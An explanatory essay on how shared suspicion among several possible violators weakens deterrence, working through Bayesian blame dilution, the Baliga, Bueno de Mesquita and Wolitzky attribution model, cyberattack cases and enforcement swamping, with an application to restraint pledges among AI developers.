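# Shared Suspicion and the Spread of Violations: When Many Actors Could Be to Blame

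## Background: suspects, blame and deterrence

Deterrence is the prevention of violations by the threat of punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh what they would gain from a crime against what they would lose. Here, a violation is any act that breaks an agreed limit, law, norm or pledge. The enforcer is whoever may punish it, such as a state, a regulator, a court, a rival or the injured party.

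An enforcer often does not know whom to punish because several actors could have committed the violation. The simplest accounts of deterrence assume that it does know. Each actor who could have committed the violation is a suspect, and attribution is the work of finding out which one did. When attribution is imperfect, the threat of punishment facing one suspect depends partly on how the others behave. For example, the threat facing a burglar may depend on whether a neighbour is also known for burglary.

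### The punishment that a violation adds

An actor considering a violation compares the gain with the punishment that the violation would add, since actors can be punished even if they comply. *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) opens by quoting the legal scholar Richard Posner, who describes the expected cost of punishment as the difference between what people can expect if they offend and what they can expect if they do not.

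Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate the effect of convicting innocent people with numbers. Suppose a court convicts a guilty person half the time and the fine is $50, so the expected fine for offending is $25. If the court never convicts the innocent, the threat deters everyone who would gain less than $25. Now suppose an innocent person has a 10% chance of conviction, while the fine and the conviction rate for the guilty stay the same. An honest person then faces an expected fine of $5, so offending adds only $20, and people who would gain between $20 and $25 start to offend.

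### Three attribution errors

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) is a game-theoretic paper prompted by cyberattacks. It divides the mistakes an enforcer can make into three types and gives a real example of each.

In a detection failure, the enforcer misses a violation. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. In a false alarm, the enforcer perceives a violation that did not take place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but it was a simulation by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. In a misidentification, the enforcer blames the wrong actor for a real violation. In 1998 US Defense Department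 investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The United States went as far as sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

Detection failures weaken deterrence by lowering the punishment that a violator can expect. False alarms weaken it by raising the punishment that a compliant actor can expect, as with the $5 above. Economists have disagreed about whether misidentification also weakens deterrence. Lando argued that people face the same risk of conviction for somebody else's crime whether or not they offend, so this risk doesn't affect their choice and the threshold stays at $25. Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that when a court convicts the wrong person, the actual offender goes free. In their example, a 10% chance of being convicted for another person's crime reduces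 the chance of being convicted for one's own from 50% to 40%, which returns the threshold to $20.

The reply seems right about the direction of the effect, but the size depends on how many culprits escape this way. Lando had already considered a version of the point, in which a wrongful conviction ends the investigation, and estimated the loss at about three percentage points of the expected sanction, even on generous assumptions. The point that matters for shared suspicion is that misidentification tempts an actor to violate mainly because someone else may be blamed for the violation.

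Lando did accept that the fear of unearned blame also matters in one case. A known mugger who lets a victim pass may expect someone else to rob that victim and the police to suspect the mugger anyway. Lando thought this effect was small. Assuming ten other possible suspects, a 50% chance that somebody else commits the crime and a 10% chance of a wrongful conviction, he put the risk at 0.5%. That figure depends heavily on the number of suspects, and would be several times larger in a pool of two or three.

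### How one actor's conduct changes suspicion of another

Suspicion is the probability that the enforcer assigns to one suspect's guilt after seeing the evidence. It depends on how well the evidence fits each suspect and how ready the enforcer already thought each one was to commit a violation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, combines the two.

Suppose that either A or B, but not both, had the opportunity to commit a violation. Each was equally likely to have it, and each would take such an opportunity 20% of the time. The chance that A had the opportunity and took it is therefore 10%, and the same holds for B. If the enforcer then discovers the violation and the evidence fits both equally well, A and B are equally likely to be responsible, so half the suspicion falls on each.

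If A's rate rises to 60%, the chance that A had the opportunity and took it rises to 30%, while B's stays at 10%. B's share of the suspicion falls to 10 parts in 40, or 25%, even though B has done nothing differently. This fall in suspicion of one actor when another becomes more likely to violate is called blame dilution.

The amount of dilution depends on the evidence. The last column below repeats the calculation for evidence that is nine times as likely to turn up when B is the culprit as when A is.

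| A's rate | B's rate | Suspicion of B, evidence fits both equally | Suspicion of B, evidence favours B nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

If the evidence favored B as the culprit by ninety-nine to one, A's change would lower suspicion of B only from 99% to about 97%, and it would have no effect if the evidence could point only to B. The bottom row shows that suspicion depends on the suspects' relative rates, a point Baliga and colleagues stress. If A and B both triple their rates, each is as suspect as before.

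The enforcer must also know, or at least guess, that A has changed. If A's new habits stay secret, the enforcer keeps dividing suspicion equally, and B gets no cover.

### Complements, substitutes and contagion

Whether B takes advantage of lower suspicion depends on how much it would gain from a violation. Suppose that the penalty for B is 100 and that the enforcer punishes B with a probability equal to its suspicion of B. Suppose also, for now, that the enforcer's opinion of B itself stays fixed. When A's rate is 20%, a violation by B adds an expected punishment of 50; when A's rate is 60%, it adds 25. If B would gain 40 from violating, it would have a net loss of 10 in the first case and a net gain of 15 in the second.

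Economists call choices like these strategic complements because more violation by one actor makes violating more attractive to the others. With strategic substitutes, it makes violating less attractive. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary 2026) gives an exact test for players with two actions each, a lower and a higher. The test uses a player's payoff from the higher action minus the payoff from the lower one. The actions are complements if this difference never falls when another player switches from lower to higher, and substitutes if it never rises. In the example, B's difference rose from −10 to +15, so A's violations and B's are complements.

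The same two actors' violations become substitutes if a violation by A puts the enforcer on alert and raises B's expected punishment from 30 to 55. B would still gain 40 from violating, but its net advantage would fall from +10 to −15. In *Networks*, a survey of the economics of social networks, Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016) give vaccination as an everyday example of substitutes, because a person's own vaccination is worth less when their contacts are immune. Their examples of complements include work on a joint project, studying, and crime. The term "complements" implies neither praise nor blame, since it describes feedback that can amplify good conduct as easily as bad.

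The labels must be fixed in advance, however. Neary shows that in any two-player game of this sort, swapping the names of one player's actions turns complements into substitutes. Here, violating is the higher action for every actor.

Contagion is a broader idea. It occurs when one actor's violations cause another's to increase, by any mechanism. Violations can be complements without producing contagion. If B had stood to gain only 10, violating would have left it 40 worse off than complying at first and 15 worse off after A's change, so it would have complied both times. Contagion can also occur without blame dilution. Jackson and colleagues describe herds, in which people copy a choice because they infer from others' behaviour that it is a good one, even though nobody's payoff depends on what others do. A developer might likewise learn from a rival's violation that a forbidden method works.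 The spread of violations therefore does not by itself show that shared suspicion caused it.

### Unseen, untraced and unpunished violations

A violator can escape punishment at several points. In *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities, including those of apprehension and of conviction given apprehension. For violations with several suspects, the useful steps to consider are whether the enforcer sees the violation, traces it to the right actor, and then punishes that actor. If an enforcer sees 80% of violations, traces half of those, and punishes half of those it traces, a violator faces a 20% chance of punishment.

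Stuxnet went undetected for about its first year. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) describes an intrusion that the victim detected but could not trace with confidence. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and other data from US military networks, a breach later named Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone or another state leaving false clues, and the United States did not retaliate.

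The strategist Fred Iklé worried about violations that go unpunished even when the enforcer knows who committed them. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, found that this was still a concern forty years later. Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states had shown little interest in doing the same with Iraq. In both cases the violator was known, but these states did not feel threatened enough to act.

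The distinction between these failures matters because blame dilution affects only tracing. If nobody sees a violation, there is no suspicion to share. Once the enforcer is certain who the culprit is, another actor's bad record cannot make the culprit less suspect. That record might still lead to a lighter punishment for other reasons, such as the enforcer having too many cases, but sparing a known violator is not an attribution error.

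Heavier penalties may not make up for poor tracing either. Nagin points out that equal changes at different links in the chain need not deter equally, and he concludes from the research that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of punishment. That research concerns individuals facing the police and prison, so it is only a rough guide to companies and states.

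### Restraint among AI developers

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI systems above a given capability level come into existence. By the end of November, the leading developers were proposing limits of their own.

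A training limit restricts which models a developer may build. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits for the whole industry in November 2026. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. A developer that trained a model to a perplexity below the agreed limit would be in violation.

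A release standard sets conditions for putting a model to use. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage of Pachocki's proposal that also calls for shared norms on how to evaluate powerful models and probe the safety arguments for them by the time of first use. Skipping the agreed tests would violate such a standard.

A safety pledge is a developer's public promise about its own conduct. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Using such a model for that research on day five, for example, would break the pledge.

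Rules on others' data or models forbid developers from taking what belongs to someone else. For example, they may ban unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Lifland and colleagues mention both distillation and outright theft as ways Chinese companies could draw on American work.

Violations of such rules can go unpunished if any of the links above fails. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and so would pass any perplexity limit. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. The proposal also names no adjudicator, so it is unclear who would enforce the limit.

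There are four views on how one developer's breaking a limit of this sort affects whether others break it too. One, which Baliga and colleagues' model supports, is that each violation encourages others because a more aggressive actor draws suspicion away from the rest. Another is that violations spread by overloading the enforcer, so that each violator runs a smaller risk of punishment even when everyone knows who did what. A third is that one violation can discourage others, for instance by putting the enforcer on alert or by using up the gain that later violators hoped for. The fourth is that developers follow their rivals for competitive reasons, with suspicion playing little part, because holding back puts a developer at a greater disadvantage once a rival has stopped doing so. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down is a competitive disadvantage.

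## The view that each violation gives cover to the others

When A violates more often, suspicion of B falls and B has more reason to violate. But if B then violates more often, the enforcer becomes more suspicious of B, which gives B a reason to hold back. Finding where this process ends requires a model in which the suspects and the enforcer all respond to each other. Baliga and colleagues supply one in their 2020 paper, where they call the suspects attackers, the enforcer the defender, and punishment retaliation.

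### Opportunity, gain, signal and punishment

The model has one enforcer and n suspects. At the start, one suspect gets an opportunity to violate with probability γ (gamma), and otherwise nobody does. Each suspect is equally likely to get the opportunity, and whoever gets it decides whether to use it.

A violation brings suspect i a private gain of x_i. The model sets the penalty at 1, so a gain of 0.4 is worth 40% of the penalty. Each suspect knows its own gain, while the enforcer knows only how likely each possible gain is. Baliga and colleagues call a suspect "more aggressive" if its gains tend to be larger, which may be because it benefits more from a violation or because punishment hurts it less. They suggest, for example, that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States because it has no vulnerable tech sector to lose.

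The enforcer then receives a signal, which stands for everything it can learn about the origin of a possible violation, such as the systems hit, the location of the servers, and the language and style of the code. Signal s appears with probability π_i^s if suspect i violated and π_0^s if nobody did. One possible signal is that nothing looks unusual, and the enforcer never punishes anyone after receiving it. Every other signal is at least as likely after a violation as when nobody has violated.

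Last, the enforcer decides whom to punish. Punishing suspect i brings it a benefit of y_i, but it also pays a cost of 1 if i is innocent. Punishment is therefore worthwhile when y_i exceeds the probability that i is innocent. An enforcer with a benefit of 0.3, for instance, punishes anyone it considers more than 70% likely to be guilty. The enforcer makes this choice after seeing the signal, and no earlier threat binds it. (A committed enforcer behaves differently, and the link between the suspects then partly breaks down.)

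### The formulas for suspicion and for the cutoff

Let p_i be the probability that suspect i uses an opportunity when it has one. The enforcer's suspicion of i after signal s is then

β_i^s = γ p_i π_i^s / (n π_0^s + γ Σ_j p_j (π_j^s − π_0^s))

This is Bayes' rule. The chance that suspect i gets an opportunity, uses it and leaves signal s is γ/n times p_i times π_i^s. Dividing that by the total chance of seeing signal s, from any suspect or a false alarm, gives the suspicion of i. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by n gives the formula above. The sum runs over all suspects, including i.

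If there are no false alarms, π_0^s is zero and γ cancels, so suspicion of i is p_i π_i^s divided by the sum of p_j π_j^s over all suspects. This is i's share of the violations that leave this kind of evidence. Both versions of the formula show blame dilution, because another suspect's rate appears only in the denominator. When that rate rises, suspicion of i falls or stays the same.

The other formula gives the smallest gain for which suspect i will violate, which the paper calls its cutoff:

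x_i* = Σ_s (π_i^s − π_0^s) r_i^s

Here r_i^s is the probability that the enforcer punishes i after signal s. The difference in brackets is how much i's violation raises the chance of that signal. Suppose a violation raises the chance of an incriminating signal from 10% to 60%, and the enforcer punishes i half the time after seeing it. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and i violates whenever its gain exceeds a quarter of the penalty. The formula extends Posner's comparison between offending and not offending to many kinds of evidence.

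In equilibrium the two formulas have to agree. The rates determine suspicion, suspicion determines punishment, punishment determines the cutoffs, and the cutoffs determine the rates.

### How far one suspect's rate raises another's

Lemma 4 of the paper states the central effect. Every rate is held fixed except suspect i's, and i and the enforcer adjust to each other until neither wants to change. The rate at which i settles never falls when the rate of another suspect, j, rises. More violation by j makes i less suspect after every signal that could lead to punishment. The enforcer then punishes i less often, i's cutoff drops, and i violates more. This makes i more suspect again, which limits the increase but cannot reverse it.

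A simplified case with two suspects shows the size of the effect. The enforcer notices every violation and never has a false alarm, but the trace doesn't identify the violator, so the evidence always fits both suspects equally well. The enforcer punishes each suspect with a probability equal to the suspicion that falls on it, because the enforcer's benefit from punishing is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suspect 2's gains are also equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its cutoff equals the suspicion that falls on it, and its violation rate is 1 minus that suspicion. The table shows suspect 2's resulting violation rate when suspect 1's is fixed at different levels.

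| Suspect 1's rate | Suspicion of suspect 2 after a violation | Suspect 2's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Suspect 2 always gets more cover when suspect 1 violates more, but the effect shrinks quickly, and most of the cover comes from there being another plausible suspect at all. Raising suspect 1's violation rate from 0.05 to 0.25 adds 0.19 to suspect 2's rate, while raising it from 0.75 to 1.00 adds only 0.05. Even if suspect 1 violates at every opportunity, suspect 2 violates just 62% of the time, because its own violations draw suspicion back to it. If suspect 1 could never be the culprit, suspect 2 would face certain punishment and would never violate.

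These limits matter when reading Wolitzky's and Baliga's comments to journalists. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* (2020), Wolitzky says that an instinct to retaliate against Russia and China after every cyberattack "gives North Korea and Iran impunity". In Kellogg Insight, Baliga goes further, saying that even France could hack the United States and Americans would probably blame Russia. Both remarks fit an enforcer that blames the same countries whatever happens. The enforcer in the model is harder to fool because it expects others to exploit its suspicions and allows for that.

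### What happens when one suspect becomes more aggressive

Lemma 4 takes a rival's higher rate as given, but suspects choose their rates. Proposition 2 starts instead with an increase in one suspect's gains and shows that every suspect's equilibrium rate then rises or stays the same.

In the proof, every suspect begins by taking every opportunity, and each then repeatedly adjusts to the others' latest rates. The rates fall step by step and settle at the equilibrium. If suspect 1's gains are larger, its rate at every step is at least as high as it would otherwise be, and by Lemma 4 so is everyone else's. The equilibrium rates are therefore at least as high too.

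In the simplified case, suppose both suspects start with gains spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each attracts half the suspicion, so each violates with probability 0.50. Now let suspect 1's gains spread evenly between 0 and 2. If its cutoff stayed at 0.50, it would violate with probability 0.75. Suspicion of suspect 2 would drop to 0.40, so suspect 2 would violate with probability 0.60, which would raise suspicion of it again.

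We can find where this process ends by solving for b, the suspicion of suspect 1. Suspicion of suspect 2 is then 1 − b. Suspect 1 violates with probability 1 − b/2 and suspect 2 with probability b. Since b must also equal suspect 1's share of the violations, b² + 3b − 2 = 0, which gives b ≈ 0.56. Suspect 1 therefore violates with probability 0.72 and suspect 2 with probability 0.56. Suspect 2 violates more often than before, even though its own gains have not changed.

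Proposition 4 explains why suspect 1's rate ends up below 0.75. If the evidence treats the suspects alike, a more aggressive suspect violates more often and attracts more suspicion, so it needs a larger gain before it will act. In the example, suspect 1's cutoff is 0.56 and suspect 2's is 0.44. In equilibrium, suspect 1 therefore violates less often and suspect 2 more often than they would with a common cutoff of 0.50, which narrows the difference between their rates from 0.25 to 0.16.

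Baliga and colleagues therefore argue that an enforcer should not ignore a suspect with little appetite for violation, because if it blamed everything on a bolder suspect, the milder one could violate freely. The paper criticises US defence strategy in 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia, since this focus encourages other countries to attack, and their attacks make China and Russia less suspect. MIT News reports that Wolitzky sees the same problem in pollution control, where singling out one of many firms polluting a river can embolden the rest.

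The effect also works in the other direction. If an enforcer becomes more willing to punish, every suspect's rate of violations falls or stays the same. If it gets better at catching one suspect in ways that cannot implicate anyone else, the others tend to behave better too, because that suspect's record now gives them less cover. In the paper's hypothetical example, the Stuxnet worm contained a technical feature unique to American cyberattacks. By learning to detect that feature, Iran would have discouraged American attacks directly and other countries' attacks indirectly.

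### Only the added risk matters

After suspect 1 becomes more aggressive, suspect 2's risk of punishment following its own violation falls from 0.50 to 0.44, but its overall risk of punishment rises. Suppose somebody always has an opportunity, and it is equally likely to be either suspect. At first, suspect 2's overall risk is 0.25, half from its own violations and half from being wrongly blamed for suspect 1's. After the change, it is 0.28, with about 0.12 from its own violations and 0.16 from suspect 1's.

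Suspect 2 violates more even though it faces more punishment overall, because its choices affect only part of its risk. It cannot change the 0.16, since when suspect 1 has the opportunity, suspect 2's choices don't affect whether a violation occurs or whom the enforcer blames. When suspect 2 has the opportunity, complying means that no violation occurs and nobody is punished, while violating brings a 0.44 chance of punishment. Suspect 2 weighs its gain against that 0.44 chance, which is lower than before. Baliga and colleagues flag the combination of more punishment and more violation as a likely source of confusion, and note that, with the other suspects' rates held fixed, a rise in one suspect's rate can raise or lower another's overall risk.

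Lando's argument about blame for other people's crimes therefore holds in this model, because an unused opportunity disappears. It would fail, as in Lando's example of the mugger, if somebody else could use the opportunity instead. Suppose suspect 1 could take over any opportunity that suspect 2 declined, and the rates and suspicions above stayed the same. Suspect 2 would then face a risk of about 0.32 (0.72 × 0.44) even if it complied, and its own violation would add only about 0.12. Cover of this kind would be much stronger than any in the published model, but it would apply only where several actors are after the same target.

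### More suspects and better evidence

When n suspects are identical and the trace doesn't show which one is responsible, each receives 1/n of the suspicion. The cutoff is then 1/n, and each suspect violates with probability 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two suspects and 0.80 for five.

A fairly good trace changes this a great deal. Suppose there are five suspects and the trace identifies the right one 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other four. The enforcer is then 80% sure that the suspect it points to is guilty and 5% sure of each of the others. If the trace identifies the violator, which happens 80% of the time, the violator has an 80% chance of being punished. If it points to someone else, that chance is 5%. The violator's overall chance of punishment is therefore 0.65, so the rate falls from 0.80 to 0.35.

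| Number of suspects | Rate when the trace names nobody | Rate when the trace is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

With the trace, adding suspects makes hardly any difference. An actor's cover therefore depends mainly on how many plausible suspects remain once the investigators have finished, rather than on how many actors were capable of the violation.

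A better trace can greatly reduce the number of violations while leaving the suspects' behaviour as closely linked as before. With two suspects and the 80% trace, doubling suspect 1's gains as before raises suspect 1's rate from 0.32 to about 0.63 and suspect 2's from 0.32 to about 0.40. Suspect 2's increase of 0.08 is slightly larger than the 0.06 in the case with no trace. The trace kept both rates low to begin with, so suspect 1's rate almost doubles, whereas without the trace it rose by less than half. Even when the trace points to suspect 2, the enforcer is now only about 72% sure that it is right.

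Some improvements in evidence even make matters worse. In an invented example in the paper, Iran is the enforcer and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. Iran punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75% sure of its guilt. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran misses a third of the attacks by either country. Every Israeli attack that Iran notices leaves a signal that points to Israel. Half of the Saudi attacks it notices leave that same signal, and the other half leave one that only Saudi Arabia could have caused. When Iran sees the signal pointing to Israel, it is 76% sure that Israel is responsible, just enough to retaliate.

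Iran now learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. This makes the signal that used to prove Saudi guilt ambiguous, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. The additional Saudi attacks make the signal pointing to Israel less convincing too. Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt falls from 76% to 62%, so it stops retaliating after that signal as well. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, and Iran punishes none of the attacks, even though it detects more of them than before.

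The example is contrived, and the sharp 75% threshold makes the collapse more dramatic. But each step shows blame dilution, and Saudi Arabia's extra attacks give Israel the cover it finally needs to attack. The paper also identifies improvements that always help, including fewer false alarms and better detection that doesn't change how accurately attackers are identified.

### Why the violations do not spiral

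Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always has exactly one equilibrium. One might expect feedback between suspects to produce at least two, one in which everyone complies because the others do and one in which everyone violates because the others do. Some models of crime waves, in which crimes use up police resources, do have several equilibria.

The proof starts by supposing that there are two equilibria. Because the suspects' choices are complements, there must be an equilibrium in which every suspect's violation rate is at least as high as in any other. Take the suspect whose rate differs by the largest proportion between this high equilibrium and a lower one. Suppose its rate is twice as high in the high equilibrium, so nobody else's has more than doubled. This suspect then accounts for at least as large a share of the violations behind every signal as in the low equilibrium.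 The enforcer is therefore at least as suspicious of it and punishes it at least as often, so its cutoff is no lower. But a suspect with the same gains and no lower cutoff cannot violate twice as often, so the two equilibria cannot differ.

The argument works because suspicion of each actor depends on how often it violates relative to the others. If everyone's violations double, each actor's share of the suspicion stays the same, and when false alarms are possible, everyone becomes more suspect because a smaller share of the alarms are false. In the simplified case, two identical suspects could not both keep violating with probability 0.80, because each would still attract half the suspicion and, at that level of risk, would prefer to violate only half the time.

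This limits what blame dilution can explain. In the model, a temporary shock does not raise violations permanently. If suspect 1's gains return to their old range, both violation rates return to 0.50. A shock that affects everyone equally also creates no cover. If both suspects' gains doubled, each would violate with probability 0.75, but suspicion would stay evenly divided and both cutoffs would remain at 0.50, so the whole increase would come from the suspects' own gains. A general rise in violations is therefore weak evidence that violators are giving each other cover. Better evidence would be a rise that began with one suspect and spread mainly to those whom investigators could confuse with that suspect.

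### What the cyber examples show

Baliga and colleagues find support for the mechanism in several real cyberattacks. They argue that heavy hacking by North Korea and Iran made cyberattacks less risky for Russia and so helped make Russia more aggressive.

Their clearest case is the attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to American authorities, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion onto North Korea. North Korea was already highly suspect because of earlier operations, including its hack of Sony Pictures. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* (2020) reports that the prosecutors who later brought charges also described the attack as a failed attempt to blame North Korea.

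This is good evidence that an attacker will hide behind a notorious suspect, but much weaker evidence that North Korea's record caused the attack or made it more likely. The U.S. Department of Justice's October 2020 press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, links the attack to a Russian grievance, the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag at the Games because of a government-sponsored doping programme. The indictment also accuses officers from the same GRU unit of attacking Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and 2016, again in support of Russian government aims. These are accusations rather than court findings, but if they are right, Russia had its own reasons to attack, and North Korea's reputation may have affected only the choice of disguise.

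The Iranian example is more doubtful. Baliga and colleagues write that Russian hackers used Iranian tools in the Middle East to hide their origin. They cite NSA (2019), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, which does not give concealment as the aim. It describes how Turla, a group widely associated with Russia, obtained Iranian hacking tools and then gained access to victims who interested it by scanning for computers that the Iranians had already broken into. *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* (2019), a statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which investigated the case with the Americans, is closer to the paper's account. It notes that the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims, and it quotes the agency's director of operations on hackers who "seek to mask their identity".

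Both motives may have played a part. But Iranian hacking made it easier for Turla to get into systems, regardless of who was suspected. Even if Turla's attacks had increased in step with Iran's, the increase could have come from easier access rather than blame dilution.

China provides the other main example. In 2009, researchers uncovered GhostNet, an intrusion into government and commercial networks around the world that came from computers in China. In their report, the possible culprits included the Chinese state and another state operating inside China to mislead observers. A May 2018 draft by Baliga and colleagues lists further possibilities from the same report, including criminal networks and patriotic hackers acting on their own. The United States appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate, as it had been after Titan Rain. A bad reputation can thus protect a suspect. If everyone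 knows that others route their attacks through China, Chinese hackers can more plausibly deny their own.

The published version seems more careful about this case than the draft. The draft suggests that a key reason for American reluctance was the strategic complementarity itself, while the published version points to the attribution problem and concern about false flags. This milder claim is easier to defend. GhostNet and Titan Rain show an enforcer holding back because it was unsure whom to blame. To tell whether one actor's aggression had raised another's, we would also need to know how often the possible culprits attacked before and after, which these cases don't show.

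False flags also differ from the mechanism in Lemma 4. In the basic model nobody disguises anything, and suspect 2 benefits from suspect 1's reputation merely because the enforcer expects suspect 1 to be guilty. A false flag changes the evidence, so Baliga and colleagues extend the model to cover it. In the extension, one attacker can imitate the others, and it prefers to imitate those who are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy, because a signal pointing to such a suspect is especially convincing and leaves little suspicion for the imitator. The Olympic attack fits that prediction about whom to imitate quite well. These examples don't test the more basic prediction that other suspects' rates rise when one suspect becomes more aggressive.

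### The assumptions that matter most

The model allows only one violation at a time. Baliga and colleagues defend this by supposing that each attacker's opportunities arrive at random moments, independently of the others', so that two never arrive at the same instant. They add that the results also hold for simultaneous attacks if each attack produces its own separate evidence and its gains and penalties don't depend on the other attacks. The one-at-a-time assumption is reasonable for separate intrusions that a victim investigates one by one. It fails if several violations have to be sorted out in a single investigation, or if punishing one violator leaves the enforcer less able to punish the next.

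Treating the violations separately also leaves out the suspects' histories. The enforcer knows how often each suspect tends to violate, but it does not learn from one case to the next or punish repeat offenders more heavily. A suspect that expected a violation to count against it in later cases would have an extra reason not to commit one, and might hold back even when other suspects' violations gave it cover.

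The model also assumes that one suspect's violation affects another only through the enforcer's beliefs, and that no suspect cares whether the enforcer punishes the others. Turla's use of Iranian tools does not fit these assumptions, and neither does a provocateur who attacks to get someone else punished. In the 2018 draft's analysis of provocation, complementarity still holds with two suspects, and a stronger wish to provoke makes both attack more.

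The view that each violation gives cover to the others can fail when there are three suspects. Suppose suspect 1 wants the enforcer to punish suspect 3. If suspect 2 becomes more aggressive, suspicion moves away from both suspect 1 and suspect 3. Suspect 1 is then less likely to be punished for its own attack, but that attack is also less likely to get suspect 3 punished. If the second effect matters more to suspect 1, suspect 2's aggression discourages it from attacking. Rivals often care about what happens to each other, so this exception may be more common in practice than its position at the end of a draft suggests.

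Finally, the enforcer has to dislike punishing the innocent, but not too much. If it didn't mind at all and punished both suspects after every violation, a violator would be certain to be punished whatever the other suspect's reputation, so neither suspect could give the other cover. If it instead insisted on being 75% sure, and the two suspects were equally likely and the trace didn't point to either one, it would never be sure enough to punish. Both suspects would then take every opportunity, so a further increase in one suspect's gains would not lead to more violations.

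Blame dilution has its effect between these extremes, where a modest fall in suspicion makes punishment noticeably less likely. A state deciding how strongly to respond to a cyberattack may well be in that position. In a court with a fixed standard of proof, however, another suspect's bad record protects the defendant only if the case would otherwise have met the standard and now falls short of it.

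## The view that violations spread by overloading the enforcer

An enforcer may know exactly who broke a rule and still be unable to punish them all. Police forces, courts and regulators have limited staff and time, so when violations exceed what they can handle, each violator's risk of punishment falls. Kleiman (2005) called this enforcement swamping in *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control, and compared offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

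Like blame dilution, swamping makes violations strategic complements, but here the enforcer runs out of capacity rather than evidence.

### Ten actors and two punishments

Suppose ten actors answer to one enforcer. Each would gain 1 from a violation, and the penalty is 3. The enforcer sees every violation and knows who committed it, but it can punish only two actors. If more than two violate, it picks two of them at random.

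A lone violator faces certain punishment and loses 2 overall. When all ten violate, each has a 20% chance of punishment, so the expected penalty is 0.6, which is less than the gain from violating.

| Number of violators | Each one's chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Net gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 |
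| 5 | 40% | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 33% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 29% | 0.86 | +0.14 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.60 | +0.40 |

The tipping point, where violating breaks even, is six violators: the enforcer's capacity times the penalty, divided by the gain (2 × 3 ÷ 1). If there are fewer, violators do better by stopping, and each one that stops raises the risk for the rest, until nobody violates. If there are more, compliant actors do better by violating too, which lowers the risk further until everybody violates.

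Full compliance and full violation are therefore both equilibria. An actor that broke the rule while everyone else complied would lose 2, and one that complied while everyone else broke it would lose 0.4. No number of violators in between is stable, because with five, each would rather stop, and with six, a seventh actor would gain by joining them.

Kleiman gives the example of a car park. Each of a thousand commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and a single warden can write 100 tickets a day. If all of them park illegally, the expected fine is only $3 each. If hardly any do, a ticket is certain. Kleiman named the two outcomes after Boston and Minneapolis, and the same drivers and warden could produce either one.

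The shared-suspicion model has only one equilibrium because suspicion depends on how often each actor violates relative to the others. Swamping, or overloading the enforcer, depends instead on the total number of violators. If that number rises from five to ten, each violator's risk of punishment falls from 40% to 20%.

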